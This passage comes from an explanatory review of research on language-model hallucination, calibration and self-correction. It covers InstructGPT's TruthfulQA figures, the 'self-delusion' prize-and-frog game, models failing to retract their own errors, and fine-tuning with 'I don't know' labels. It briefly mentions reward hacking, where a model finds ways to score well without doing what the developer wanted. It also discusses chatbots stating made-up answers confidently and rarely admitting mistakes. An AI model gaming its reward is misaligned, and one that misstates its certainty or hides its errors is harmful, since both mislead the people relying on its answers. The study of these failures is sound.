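*FLAME* (Lin, Luyu Gao and colleagues) provides some indirect support. It found that fine-tuning on more factual responses didn't necessarily make a model more factual. This makes sense if some of those responses contained facts the model didn't know, but it is puzzling if true examples simply teach a model to tell the truth. The result doesn't show that unknown facts were the cause.

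### The InstructGPT objection

One of the first comments under Goldberg's post pointed to evidence that seemed to show the opposite. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written, then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on which answers people preferred. According to the commenter, a chart in the paper showed that the supervised models hallucinated less than both GPT-3 and the models trained with reinforcement learning.

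The commenter read the chart correctly. OpenAI's announcement of the new models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), reported hallucination rates of 41% for GPT-3, 8% for the supervised version and 17% for InstructGPT.

But these figures cover only what Ouyang and colleagues call closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where the answer should contain only information from the material provided. These are the first of Goldberg's three kinds of request. The person who wrote the example and the model have the same article, so there is little difference in their knowledge. Imitation should therefore work well here, and it did. We can infer almost nothing from this result about a question like Schulman's, which the model has to answer from memory.

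Another commenter, citing the paper's breakdown by model size, replied that the supervised model hallucinated less than InstructGPT only at the largest size, 175 billion parameters. The commenter added that the reinforcement-trained models had larger advantages in other respects, such as attempting the right task. This defence is weaker, because the largest model is the most relevant to later chatbots and failing to follow an instruction is a different fault from making things up.

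*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also reports results on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, where answers do have to come from memory. An appendix to the longer version of the paper shows how often answers were true, and how often they were both true and informative. An answer like "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The table gives the results for the largest models.

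| Answers on TruthfulQA | GPT-3 | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not true | 72% | 49% | 25% | 29% |
| True but uninformative | 3% | 24% | 0% | 2% |
| True and informative | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |

(InstructGPT also had reinforcement learning, but mixed with more training on ordinary text.)

These results partly support both sides. The reinforcement-trained models gave far more answers that were true and useful, as Schulman and Goldberg would expect. But supervised fine-tuning didn't make GPT-3 less truthful. The supervised model gave fewer untrue answers than GPT-3, mostly because it gave more uninformative ones.

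In another test, the prompt told the supervised model to answer "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. The share of untrue answers fell from 49% to 15%, while the share of true and informative answers fell only from 27% to 21%. If the model had declined to answer at random, it would have lost about half of its true and informative answers, so it seems to have had some information about which answers were unreliable. However, the prompt also warned against common myths, which could have corrected some answers directly.

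TruthfulQA is an imperfect test of knowledge mismatch because the argument is about facts the model never learned, and a model that repeats a popular myth may also have read the truth. Other models graded these answers, and where people graded them, reinforcement learning's advantage over GPT-3 was significant but small.

The two kinds of training differed in other ways besides feedback. The researchers ran the supervised models through their examples 16 times, although the loss on new examples began to rise after the first pass. They started the reinforcement learning from a different supervised model, which had seen the examples only twice. They also told the people who ranked answers for the reward to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness. The InstructGPT results therefore can't show whether grading a model on the truth of its answers would work better than imitation.

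### Does fine-tuning add the missing knowledge?

Other commenters thought Schulman's argument assumed that fine-tuning leaves the model's stored facts unchanged. If developers fine-tune only the last few layers, the model might learn to answer "Solo" without storing anything about the film. But if training adjusts every parameter, the model can store the new fact too. The next time someone asks about the film, the model will be more likely to answer "Solo", and that answer will be correct. One commenter compared this to pretraining, which, he said, doesn't teach a model to lie.

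This is a good point about the questions in the training examples, but users mostly ask other questions. A later commenter gave the example of fine-tuning a model on the populations of some countries. Even if the model stores every figure, it still lacks the figures for the countries left out. But because each population question in the examples was followed by a definite number, the model has learned to give a definite number for those countries too.

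The comparison with pretraining doesn't help the critics either, because base models also make up answers, such as birthdays they have never read.

Some evidence also suggests that full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, can harm a model. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) compared it with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. With LoRA, models learned little more than the style of the examples. Full fine-tuning changed them more deeply, but it also degraded their knowledge and made hallucination more likely. The made-up parts of their answers often consisted of words from the fine-tuning examples. These results count against the idea that full fine-tuning simply adds knowledge, but they don't test Schulman's argument directly, since borrowed words could appear even if the model had known every fact in the examples.

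### What imitation leaves out

Suppose one model can correctly give the capitals of most countries but few of their populations, and another can give most of the populations but few of the capitals. A developer fine-tunes both on the same thousand answers. The first model should learn to hedge about populations and the second about capitals, but the hedges in those answers can't be right for both. Each model can still learn to hedge when it is uncertain, to the extent that its uncertainty matches that of the people who wrote the answers, but the examples don't correct it where the two differ.

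Examples written by other people lack information about what this particular model knows. Reinforcement learning can provide it, but so can simpler methods. A developer could first ask the model each question, compare its answers with a key, and write "I don't know" into the training examples wherever it was wrong. The model would then learn from those examples by ordinary imitation. Goldberg's claim that developers must use reinforcement learning is easier to defend on his own definition, which includes any method that scores the model's answers from outside. His argument doesn't support the claim on the usual, narrower definition.

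Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically supply the right information either. Gao argues that it encourages calibration because a model that is consistently too confident or too timid will earn less reward. That is true only if the reward penalizes overconfidence, and human raters may reward it instead, since they often prefer answers without hedges. Gao worries that a model will find ways to score well without doing what the developer wanted. He suggests penalizing changes in the model's confidence lightly and all other changes heavily. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model treats both kinds of change alike.

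Goldberg also points out that a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it, so he suggests starting with supervised examples of declining and then moving to reinforcement learning. The reward might work much like the test scoring Kalai and colleagues propose, though he warns that the balance is hard to get right, and a model could learn to decline far too often.

Schulman proposed a similar split, with imitation teaching a model how to express doubt, question a premise or admit a mistake, and reinforcement learning teaching it when to. He didn't think OpenAI's reward models were good enough for this at the time. The models predicted which of two answers a person would prefer, but not how much better it was, and the people ranking the answers often lacked the information to check them.

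## What goes wrong when a model treats its own words as evidence?

Suppose someone asks a language model for a woman's birthday, which never appeared in its training text, and the model writes "She was born on 7 March". If the next question is about her star sign, the model will probably answer "Pisces" and give that word a probability close to 100%. That confidence would be justified in the training text, because a writer who gives someone's birthday nearly always knows it. But the model guessed this date, so the chance that she is a Pisces is still only about one in twelve.

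A model that imitates better-informed writers will make confident guesses. It makes a second error when it treats a guess as evidence, which can happen once the guess is part of the text it uses to predict what comes next.

### The prize and the frog

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call the error self-delusion and explain it with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of these games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

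When the model only watches the expert, it predicts well. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 before the expert moves, and once the expert opens box 1, it predicts the prize with certainty.

Suppose the model now plays, choosing each box with the probability it assigns to the expert choosing it. This means it picks a box at random. Whichever box it picks, the record shows that choice where the expert's would normally be, so the model again predicts the prize with certainty. But it will find the frog half the time.

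The model goes wrong when it treats its own choice as an observation of what an expert did. Ortega and colleagues say the model should treat the choice as an intervention, a term from the study of cause and effect for a change made from outside the system. The table applies Bayes' rule to both cases.

| | Choice as observation | Choice as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the prize is in box 1, before choosing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
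| Chance of choosing box 1 if the prize is there | 1 | 1/2 |
| Chance of choosing box 1 if the prize is in box 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Chance that the prize is in box 1, after choosing it | (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1 | (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2 |

The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, so it revealed the location. The model's choice couldn't depend on the location, so its chance of choosing box 1 is the same in both arrangements and cancels out. If θ is the box with the prize and *a* is the box chosen, the two predictions are

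P(prize | *a*) = Σ P(prize | θ, *a*) × P(θ | *a*) = 1

P(prize | do(*a*)) = Σ P(prize | θ, *a*) × P(θ) = 1/2

where each sum is over the two boxes and "do" marks an intervention. The second formula keeps the original probabilities for θ. A model can learn where the prize is by opening a box, but not by choosing one.

In longer games, the error can persist despite evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues simulated a model playing five slot machines, of which the best paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert played the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model treats its own choices as the expert's, playing machine 3 raises that machine's odds of being the best, relative to any other machine, by a factor of six. A loss should cut those odds to a third, so a losing play still doubles them overall. After one losing play, the model's probability that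 machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to about 8%.

In one of three sample runs, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times and wasn't the best. In another run, the model settled mostly on a different wrong machine, and it found the right one only in the third. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it played the best machine in 14 of the final 15 rounds across three runs.

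### When the error doesn't arise

Self-delusion requires a factor that influenced the expert but is hidden from the model. If the model has access to the prize's location, its choice adds no information and the two calculations agree, as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also notes. The same is true if the context reveals the hidden factor. When a user pastes in a biography that gives the woman's birthday, the model can safely work out her star sign from it.

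Between these extremes, according to *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), the error should be small if most of the evidence about the hidden factor comes from the world's responses, and large if most of it comes from the expert's choices. A chatbot answering from memory is more prone to this error because it gets no outside response between sentences. A model that writes and runs a program at least gets outside evidence from the error messages.

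Whether a model's choice is evidence also depends on whether the choice causes the outcome. If someone always put the prize in the chosen box after the model chose, the choice would be good evidence of where the prize is. The same is true in fiction. If a model writes that a character in its own story was born on 7 March, it can correctly infer that she is a Pisces, because its own words set her birthday.

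### What the remedy needs

Ortega and colleagues propose training the model while it plays. Only the expert knows where the prize is. The model predicts which box the expert would open, then picks its own box using those probabilities. The expert says which box they would have opened, and the model receives a log loss on its prediction. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, because it concerns what the expert would have done in the model's place. The model then predicts what is in the box it picked, opens it, and receives a log loss on that prediction too. They call this factual teaching.

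After enough rounds, the model will have found the prize in about half the boxes it chose. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the model minimizes its expected loss by giving the prize a probability of 1/2. The training data now reflect that the model's choices were independent of where the prize was, so it can learn this probability without a concept of interventions.

Recorded games can't provide this. The prize was in box 1 in every recording where the expert opened box 1, so even a million recordings would contain no frogs. If the model picks box 1 while following a recording in which the expert opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Switching to a recording that starts with box 1 doesn't help, because in that game the prize was in box 1. Ortega and colleagues describe learning to act from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden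 factors. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes several later methods that need an expert who can respond, a simulator, or both.

(Real text does contain some frogs, since people write about guesses that turned out wrong. Whether a corpus could contain enough of them is the subject of a later section.)

To correct false certainty, though, a model may need only the outcomes. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on games in which experts opened a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had new secret settings each time. The experts knew the whole code and never needed a second attempt, so the model learned to expect the lock to open once it had set the last switches.

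The researchers then trained the model on its own games, marked as failures when the lock stayed shut. The gap between its predictions and the true chance of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18, where zero is a perfect match. But it found the right code only slightly more often (17.1%, up from 16.3%). Like the people in the calibration experiments, it learned how often it was right without getting much better at the task.

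Douglas and colleagues argue that neither a larger model nor more expert games would have fixed this, because the data would still contain only the choices of people who knew the code. Training a model on its own output isn't enough either. Ortega and colleagues warn that learning again from its own text in a web corpus will only confirm a model's delusions. The padlock games helped because they included the failures.

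A model's own actions can also mislead it about who is acting. In another game that Douglas and colleagues describe, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. If a model learns from players who choose at random and then imitates the winners, it starts with a heart two thirds of the time, as the winners did. Starting with a diamond would be better, because the model would then choose diamonds in the other two rounds and win. But the players in its training data chose at random, so most of those who started with a diamond lost.

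### Does writing like an expert make it worse?

The blogger nostalgebraist applies the argument to chatbots in *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*. He imagines a document whose author claims to be a physics professor at Princeton and says which simulation method is best in an obscure field. A reader who has never heard of the method can infer that the claim about it is probably true, and that the author won't withdraw it a few paragraphs later. Training on text rewards a model for both inferences. When the model writes such a document itself, it may invent the method, but it will then continue as though a real professor had recommended it.

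Developers then fine-tune chatbots to write like an ideal expert on whatever the user asks about. nostalgebraist suggests this makes the model rely even more on claims it has made up.

An example adapted from Douglas and colleagues shows how a model can become overconfident by treating its own words as evidence. Suppose a model has to say who wrote a paper, ten researchers are equally likely, and it picks "Maxwell" at random. If it then treats that answer as coming from a careless commenter who is right half the time, it should give Maxwell a 50% probability. If it treats the answer as coming from an expert who is right 95% of the time, it should give him 95%. The correct probability is 10% in both cases, so the model becomes more overconfident as it assumes a more reliable source.

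This is a hypothesis, and nostalgebraist offers no experiment to test it. Like Schulman, he also attributes some of chatbots' overconfidence to training examples whose writers don't know what the model knows. He concedes that a model's own text can sometimes be informative. In a long sum, for example, each line can contain a result that the model hadn't calculated before.

One commenter asked whether the argument needs experts at all. Good writing of any kind rarely includes corrections, so a model trained to produce good writing would rarely correct itself. This simpler account could explain why chatbots rarely admit mistakes, even if they have low confidence in their own claims. But it doesn't predict that a model's confidence in an answer will rise once it has written the answer down.

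Another commenter gave an example in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1, while working on a maths problem, began to state a fact it hadn't yet worked out, then stopped and went back to work it out. That counts against any claim that models must always behave like the professor, but nostalgebraist makes a weaker claim. He expects the problem only where later training doesn't clearly discourage it. A third commenter listed several methods for improving calibration and expected the problem to shrink over time.

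Another objection was that the professor might have invented the method and want to promote it, which nostalgebraist accepted as a flaw in his example. This possible bias also suggests that a model trained on real experts should learn to discount some of what they say.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by measuring how much a base model and its fine-tuned version each gain in confidence after seeing their own answers. The experiments below show how chatbots treat their own answers, but they don't compare them with base models.

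### Does seeing its own answer raise a model's confidence?

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) put 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers, to the chatbot model Gemma 3 12B. The researchers then asked each question again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, rescaled to be calibrated.

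When the model received no other information, seeing its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by an average of 21 percentage points. When the answer was hidden, its average confidence hardly changed. When the model could see its first answer, it never changed that answer unless it also received advice against it. This resembles the error in the prize-or-frog game, because the model's own choice contained no new information about the city.

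In a much easier task, choosing the even number from a pair, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model changed 75% of these replacements, compared with 9% of the answers it had actually given, so it wasn't simply copying.

But the effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the first answer came from a different language model. The model then changed that answer about as often when the answer was visible (33%) as when it was hidden (31%). So self-delusion can't be the whole explanation, because a model that merely failed to tell its own words from others' should have given both equal weight.

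Kumaran and colleagues attribute the difference to a drive for consistency, which psychologists have also found in people. nostalgebraist's hypothesis could also explain it. Fine-tuning may have taught the model that answers in its own part of a conversation are usually right. It had no such reason to trust the other model, which the prompt described only as similar in size.

The model also gave too much weight to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden and it was told that another model had chosen the opposite one, it lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule allows. If its initial confidence was below about 77%, it usually switched its answer even when the other model was described as 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss.

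### Do models correct their own mistakes?

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted identical errors, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, into either the user's message or the model's own unfinished reply. A model's "blind spot" is the relative drop in its accuracy when the error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. A drop from 80% to 28%, for example, would be a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average across 14 open chatbot models was 64.5%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

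The two conditions differ both in who made the error and in where the model can object to it. After an error in the user's message, the model starts a new reply, which gives it an obvious place to object, whereas correcting an error in its own reply means interrupting the text. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these two differences.

Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89%. It raised accuracy from 4.5% to 79% in the version of Qwen3 32B that answers without reasoning first. So the model could often correct the errors but rarely did so without the added word. Writers often follow "Wait" with a correction, so a model that has learned to predict text should do the same.

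This fits the first commenter's explanation. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in five collections of ordinary fine-tuning examples, and the typical example in each contained none. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Those examples were fixed text, but reasoning models wrote them, and developers often train such models on graded answers.

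Tsui measured the blind spot using errors he had inserted. When he instead took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them, possibly because they didn't know enough to recognise the rest.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied mistakes that models seemed able to recognise. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked separately where she was born. The researchers kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted in this way, and let it continue writing after each one. Three chatbot models retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and the type of question.

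Yang and Jia also trained probes on other questions to detect whether a model's internal activity represented an answer as true. Just after a model wrote an answer, the probes were better at predicting whether the model would retract it than whether it was right. Shifting the activity towards "false" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, including many correct ones.

We would expect this if writing an answer made the model treat it as fact. But the probes measured the activity only after the answer, so the model may already have treated the answer as true and chosen it for that reason. Further training on answers marked right or wrong raised the share of mistakes that Llama 3.1 8B retracted on one set of questions from 26% to 85%. It also made the model retract more correct answers, which made up about 22% of its retractions, compared with 10% before.

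*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes that a model check its work in a new session, where the text no longer appears to be its own. The results on hidden answers suggest that this could remove some false confidence, but Tsui's test on models' own errors suggests that many mistakes would remain.

Sampling many separate answers, as Nakkiran and colleagues do, also avoids the problem, because the model generates each answer without the others in its context. The woman's supposed birthday and star sign would then vary from one answer to the next.

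## Can fixed examples teach a model to say what it does not know?

Fine-tuning can train a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it got wrong. This can help with other questions only if something inside the model differs between questions it knows the answer to and questions it doesn't. Otherwise the model can only memorise which training questions go with "I don't know".

### Does pretraining leave a signal of ignorance?

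Some early evidence came from Kadavath and colleagues, who tested Anthropic base models in 2022. They had each model answer questions in its own words, then showed it one of its answers and asked whether that answer was true. The answers a model rated more than 50% likely to be true were right substantially more often than its answers overall, and the gap grew with model size.

Without worked examples in the prompt, these ratings were poorly calibrated. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less for discrimination. Each example included an answer already marked true or false, so a few of these labels corrected the ratings, much as a round of feedback did for people. The model already had most of its ability to tell better answers from worse ones.

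Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would answer correctly from the question alone, without seeing a finished answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained that question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". After this training, the largest model was well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.864.

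Some of this carried over to new situations. The model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, the estimate rose to 78%, although the training had used only questions without accompanying text. But on a task where it guessed the last word of a passage, its estimates had a Brier score of 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. When the researchers added that task and two others to the training, the score improved to 0.108.

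This training adjusted the whole network, so it can't show how much of the signal was there beforehand. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal more directly. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many with a recognisable meaning. These autoencoders had learned their features from the activity of Gemma 2 base models on ordinary pretraining text, without any labels for right or wrong.

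The researchers asked the base model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The "unknown" feature responded to an invented player called Wilson Brown, to the film "20 Angry Men" and to the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". It was also active more often for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

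Ferrando and colleagues needed graded answers to find these features, but not to create them. The features are therefore better evidence than a probe, which researchers fit to graded answers.

They then altered the same features in the chat version of the smallest model. When they amplified the "unknown" feature, the model refused nearly every question about unknown names and also one about a famous player. When they amplified the "known" feature, it made up facts about Wilson Brown. When they stopped the model from using the "unknown" feature, it refused far less often. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Google had fine-tuned the chat model on some examples that encourage refusals, and those examples seem to have connected the existing "unknown" feature to refusals.

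Recognising a person's name isn't enough to know a particular fact about them, though. A model's training text may include a lot about a woman but not her birthday, and a feature that responds to her name would then make the model more likely to guess the date.

### A signal the model doesn't fully use

Newer models also seem to contain more information about when to abstain than their answers reflect. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including two from the Qwen 3.5 family. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of an admission such as "I don't know". The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the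 unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

The researchers traced this preference to about 5% of each network's components. The components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the preference. A small classifier based on these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did.

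But nobody could have answered the unanswerable questions in this study, because some had no definite answer and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. For a model, noticing that a passage lacks information may be quite different from noticing that it doesn't know a fact.

The wording of a question can also affect whether a model admits ignorance. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite when asked which type of coal is brown and fibrous. When the same question began with "Do you know the answer?", the model claimed ignorance. In another example, it admitted ignorance when asked directly but gave a detailed wrong answer to the longer version. Further training made its replies consistent in both cases. These examples are hand-picked, but they show why a developer might want to train a model to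 admit ignorance instead of relying on whatever signal it already has.

### Writing "I don't know" into the examples

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this with PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. Their procedure had four steps:

1. **Sample.** They asked the model each question 170 times, using ten different prompts. One question in their data was "Where is Benedict located?"
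2. **Grade.** They compared the answers with the correct one, Hubbard County. The model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas, and none was right.
3. **Label.** They replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" if the model had never produced it. For "Who founded Science of Mind?", which the model could answer, they kept "Ernest Holmes".
4. **Train.** They fine-tuned the model to reproduce the labels.

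By this test, the model didn't know the answers to 36% of the questions in the dataset.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model without the third step, on equal parts known and unknown facts, all with correct answers. The model learned the known facts quickly and the unknown ones slowly. When they stopped training at the best point, it answered 43.0% of new questions correctly. It had learned few of the unknown facts by then, and across the different mixtures they tested, removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes through the data, the model had memorised everything, and its accuracy on new questions had fallen to 38.8%.

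Training on unknown facts made the model worse at recalling facts it had known well. When every training example was an unknown fact, the model's accuracy on new questions that the base model had reliably answered was 95.6% with early stopping but 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Learning unknown facts of one type, such as where places are, also lowered accuracy on other types, such as who founded a company.

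These results partly confirm Schulman and Goldberg's prediction that training a model on correct answers it doesn't know can teach it to make things up. Such examples made the model less accurate on facts it already knew, but mainly once it had memorised the examples, and a developer could avoid most of the harm by stopping training early. The experiment couldn't show whether such examples also make a model less likely to say it doesn't know, because this model answered every question from the start.

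Relabelling the unknown facts changed the results considerably. The table shows the outcomes per 100 test questions, calculated from the paper's figures for accuracy and the share of questions answered.

| Training labels for unknown facts | Length of training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Stopped early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Correct answers | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
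| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With the new labels, 61.8% of the answers the model chose to give were right, however long it was trained. With early stopping, it gave about 7 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the model trained on correct answers, and about 35 fewer wrong ones. Declining the same share of questions (41%) at random would have lost about 18 right answers per 100, so the model had learned something about which new questions to decline. It would still score lower than the other model on an exam that gives no credit for "I don't know".

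Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, partly because the labelling was so expensive. It took more than 15 million runs of the model.

### Why the labels have to fit the model

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) suggests how these labels carry over to new questions. During fine-tuning, a model can reduce its loss on familiar questions by using what it learned in pretraining. That knowledge helps little with unfamiliar questions, so the model learns to give each label a probability that matches how often it appears among the unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. It then gives the labels similar probabilities when users ask unfamiliar questions.

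They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version of the data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were A, B, C and D equally often. In another, the answers were only B or C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities moved towards 25% for each letter. The second model's moved towards 50% each for B and C, whichever answer was right.

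The researchers compared three sets of labels for trivia questions. The first gave the correct answer to every question, and the model trained on it gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. The second used "I don't know" for questions that the base model got wrong in most of 12 attempts, and the model trained on it said "I don't know" more often as familiarity fell. The third had as many "I don't know" labels as the second but placed them without regard to what the model knew, and the model trained on it said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not a question was familiar.

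That last result is the most relevant to whether text alone can teach a model to admit ignorance. Both models learned by ordinary imitation and saw the same phrase equally often, but only the one whose labels matched its own successes and failures learned when to use it.

Each of those matching labels records the result of a test on Llama 2. If the model had known different facts, the labels would have been on different questions. So the finished file, though fixed, is stored outcome feedback rather than static text, because the model's own answers determined its contents.

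If fine-tuning on such a file succeeds, that is evidence that a model can learn from stored grades without any reward, but not that it could have learned without the grades.

Stored grades can also go out of date. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, point out that it would be difficult to train a model to answer questions and judge its own uncertainty at the same time, because which of its answers were correct would keep changing as it learned. In Gekhman and colleagues' longest runs without "I don't know" labels, for example, the model forgot facts that an earlier test had marked as known.

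### Teaching degrees of confidence

The same method can teach a model to state how confident it is. In an early test, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) used arithmetic because GPT-3's ability at it was so unlike people's. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on problems like 2 × 3 × 7, so it couldn't have succeeded by copying how sure people sound about arithmetic.

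The researchers divided the questions into types, such as subtracting numbers of a certain length, and tested GPT-3 on 100 questions of each type. If it got 19% of a type right, they labeled every question of that type "19%", whether or not GPT-3 had answered it correctly. These labels are crude, since even "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low one if GPT-3 failed most multiplications of two-digit numbers. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 of its own answers to addition and subtraction questions, each with its label.

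The results on other kinds of question were mixed. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, the trained model's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.341 for always stating the one number that worked best in training. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, about the same as the constant number (0.153) and worse than the probabilities GPT-3 gave its answers before this training (0.104).

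In another version, GPT-3 expressed its confidence in words instead of numbers. A scale from "lowest" to "highest" worked slightly worse than a scale made of the names John, Sam, Matt, Dan and Tom. So the ordinary meanings of the confidence words, which GPT-3 could have learned in pretraining, gave it no advantage, and it learned what each label meant from the record of its own accuracy.

Later work needed fewer graded answers. Kapoor and colleagues sampled answers from LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, had another language model grade them, and trained each model to predict the grades. They found that about 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat simpler methods and worked almost as well as 20,000. That is far too few to teach a model fact by fact what it knows, so the training probably drew on information the model already had. But a probe that read the final layer without changing the network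 did noticeably worse on open-ended questions, which suggests that not all of the information was in an easily readable form.

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, based the confidence labels on how much the model's answers varied. They sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions and calculated the share of samples that gave each answer. They then adjusted these shares to match how often the answers were correct. For example, if answers with a 70% share are right only half the time, their confidence becomes 50%. They converted each adjusted figure into one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", attached the phrase to the answer and fine-tuned the model on these labelled answers.

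The table compares the confidence the models stated when simply asked for it with what they stated after this training. The questions came from MMLU and from SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations.

| Model and questions | AUROC when simply asked | AUROC after training | Accuracy when simply asked | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.59 | 0.69 | 64% | 60% |
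| Llama 3B, MMLU | 0.55 | 0.74 | 61% | 53% |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.54 | 0.63 | 72% | 71% |
| Llama 3B, SocialIQA | 0.55 | 0.78 | 69% | 65% |

Before training, the Llama model's confidence on SocialIQA was almost unrelated to its accuracy. Its lowest-confidence answers were right 68% of the time, and its highest-confidence answers 65%. After training, answers given with high or very high confidence were right 83% of the time. In all four cases, confidence became a better predictor of which answers were right, though accuracy fell by 1 to 8 points.

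The grades contributed much of the improvement. When the researchers trained the same model on its raw shares, without adjusting them against correct answers, its AUROC on SocialIQA was 0.68 instead of 0.78. Hager and colleagues leave open whether the trained confidence would carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and they did not test models with more than 8 billion parameters.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

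A model can learn to decline questions it would get wrong without learning anything about itself. Few people know the populations of small towns in Minnesota, and models often can't give them correctly either. A model that learned to answer obscure questions with "I don't know" would do well on most tests of this ability, and it could learn from ordinary text which subjects are obscure.

Comparing models that know different things can show whether a model has learned to judge its own knowledge or only how hard questions are in general. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, that had the same architecture but different pretraining text. They used 650 trivia questions that only A got right and 826 that only B got right. Each model was more confident on its own set. A's average estimate was 46% on its own set and 41% on B's, while B's was 48% on its own set and 41% on A's. If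 the models had learned only how hard questions are in general, both should have been more confident on whichever set was easier.

So the models had some self-knowledge. The differences are only 5 to 7 points, but they may understate that knowledge, because questions that one model gets right and a similar model gets wrong are often borderline for both. On borderline questions, even perfect self-knowledge would produce only a modest gap.

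The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's success, using the other model's graded answers. B learned to predict A's success as well as A did, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both. A was slightly worse than B at predicting B's success (0.846 compared with 0.872). A different model could therefore learn most of what these models learned about their own success. But A and B were trained on some of the same text and got many of the same questions right, so comparing them was a poor test of self-knowledge.

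Kapoor and colleagues found stronger evidence that a model has no special access to its own uncertainty. Mistral 7B learned to predict which of LLaMA-2 7B's answers were correct more accurately than LLaMA-2 itself did. A classifier did about as well as the probe using general-purpose text embeddings from a separate program, which had no access to the answering model's internal activity.

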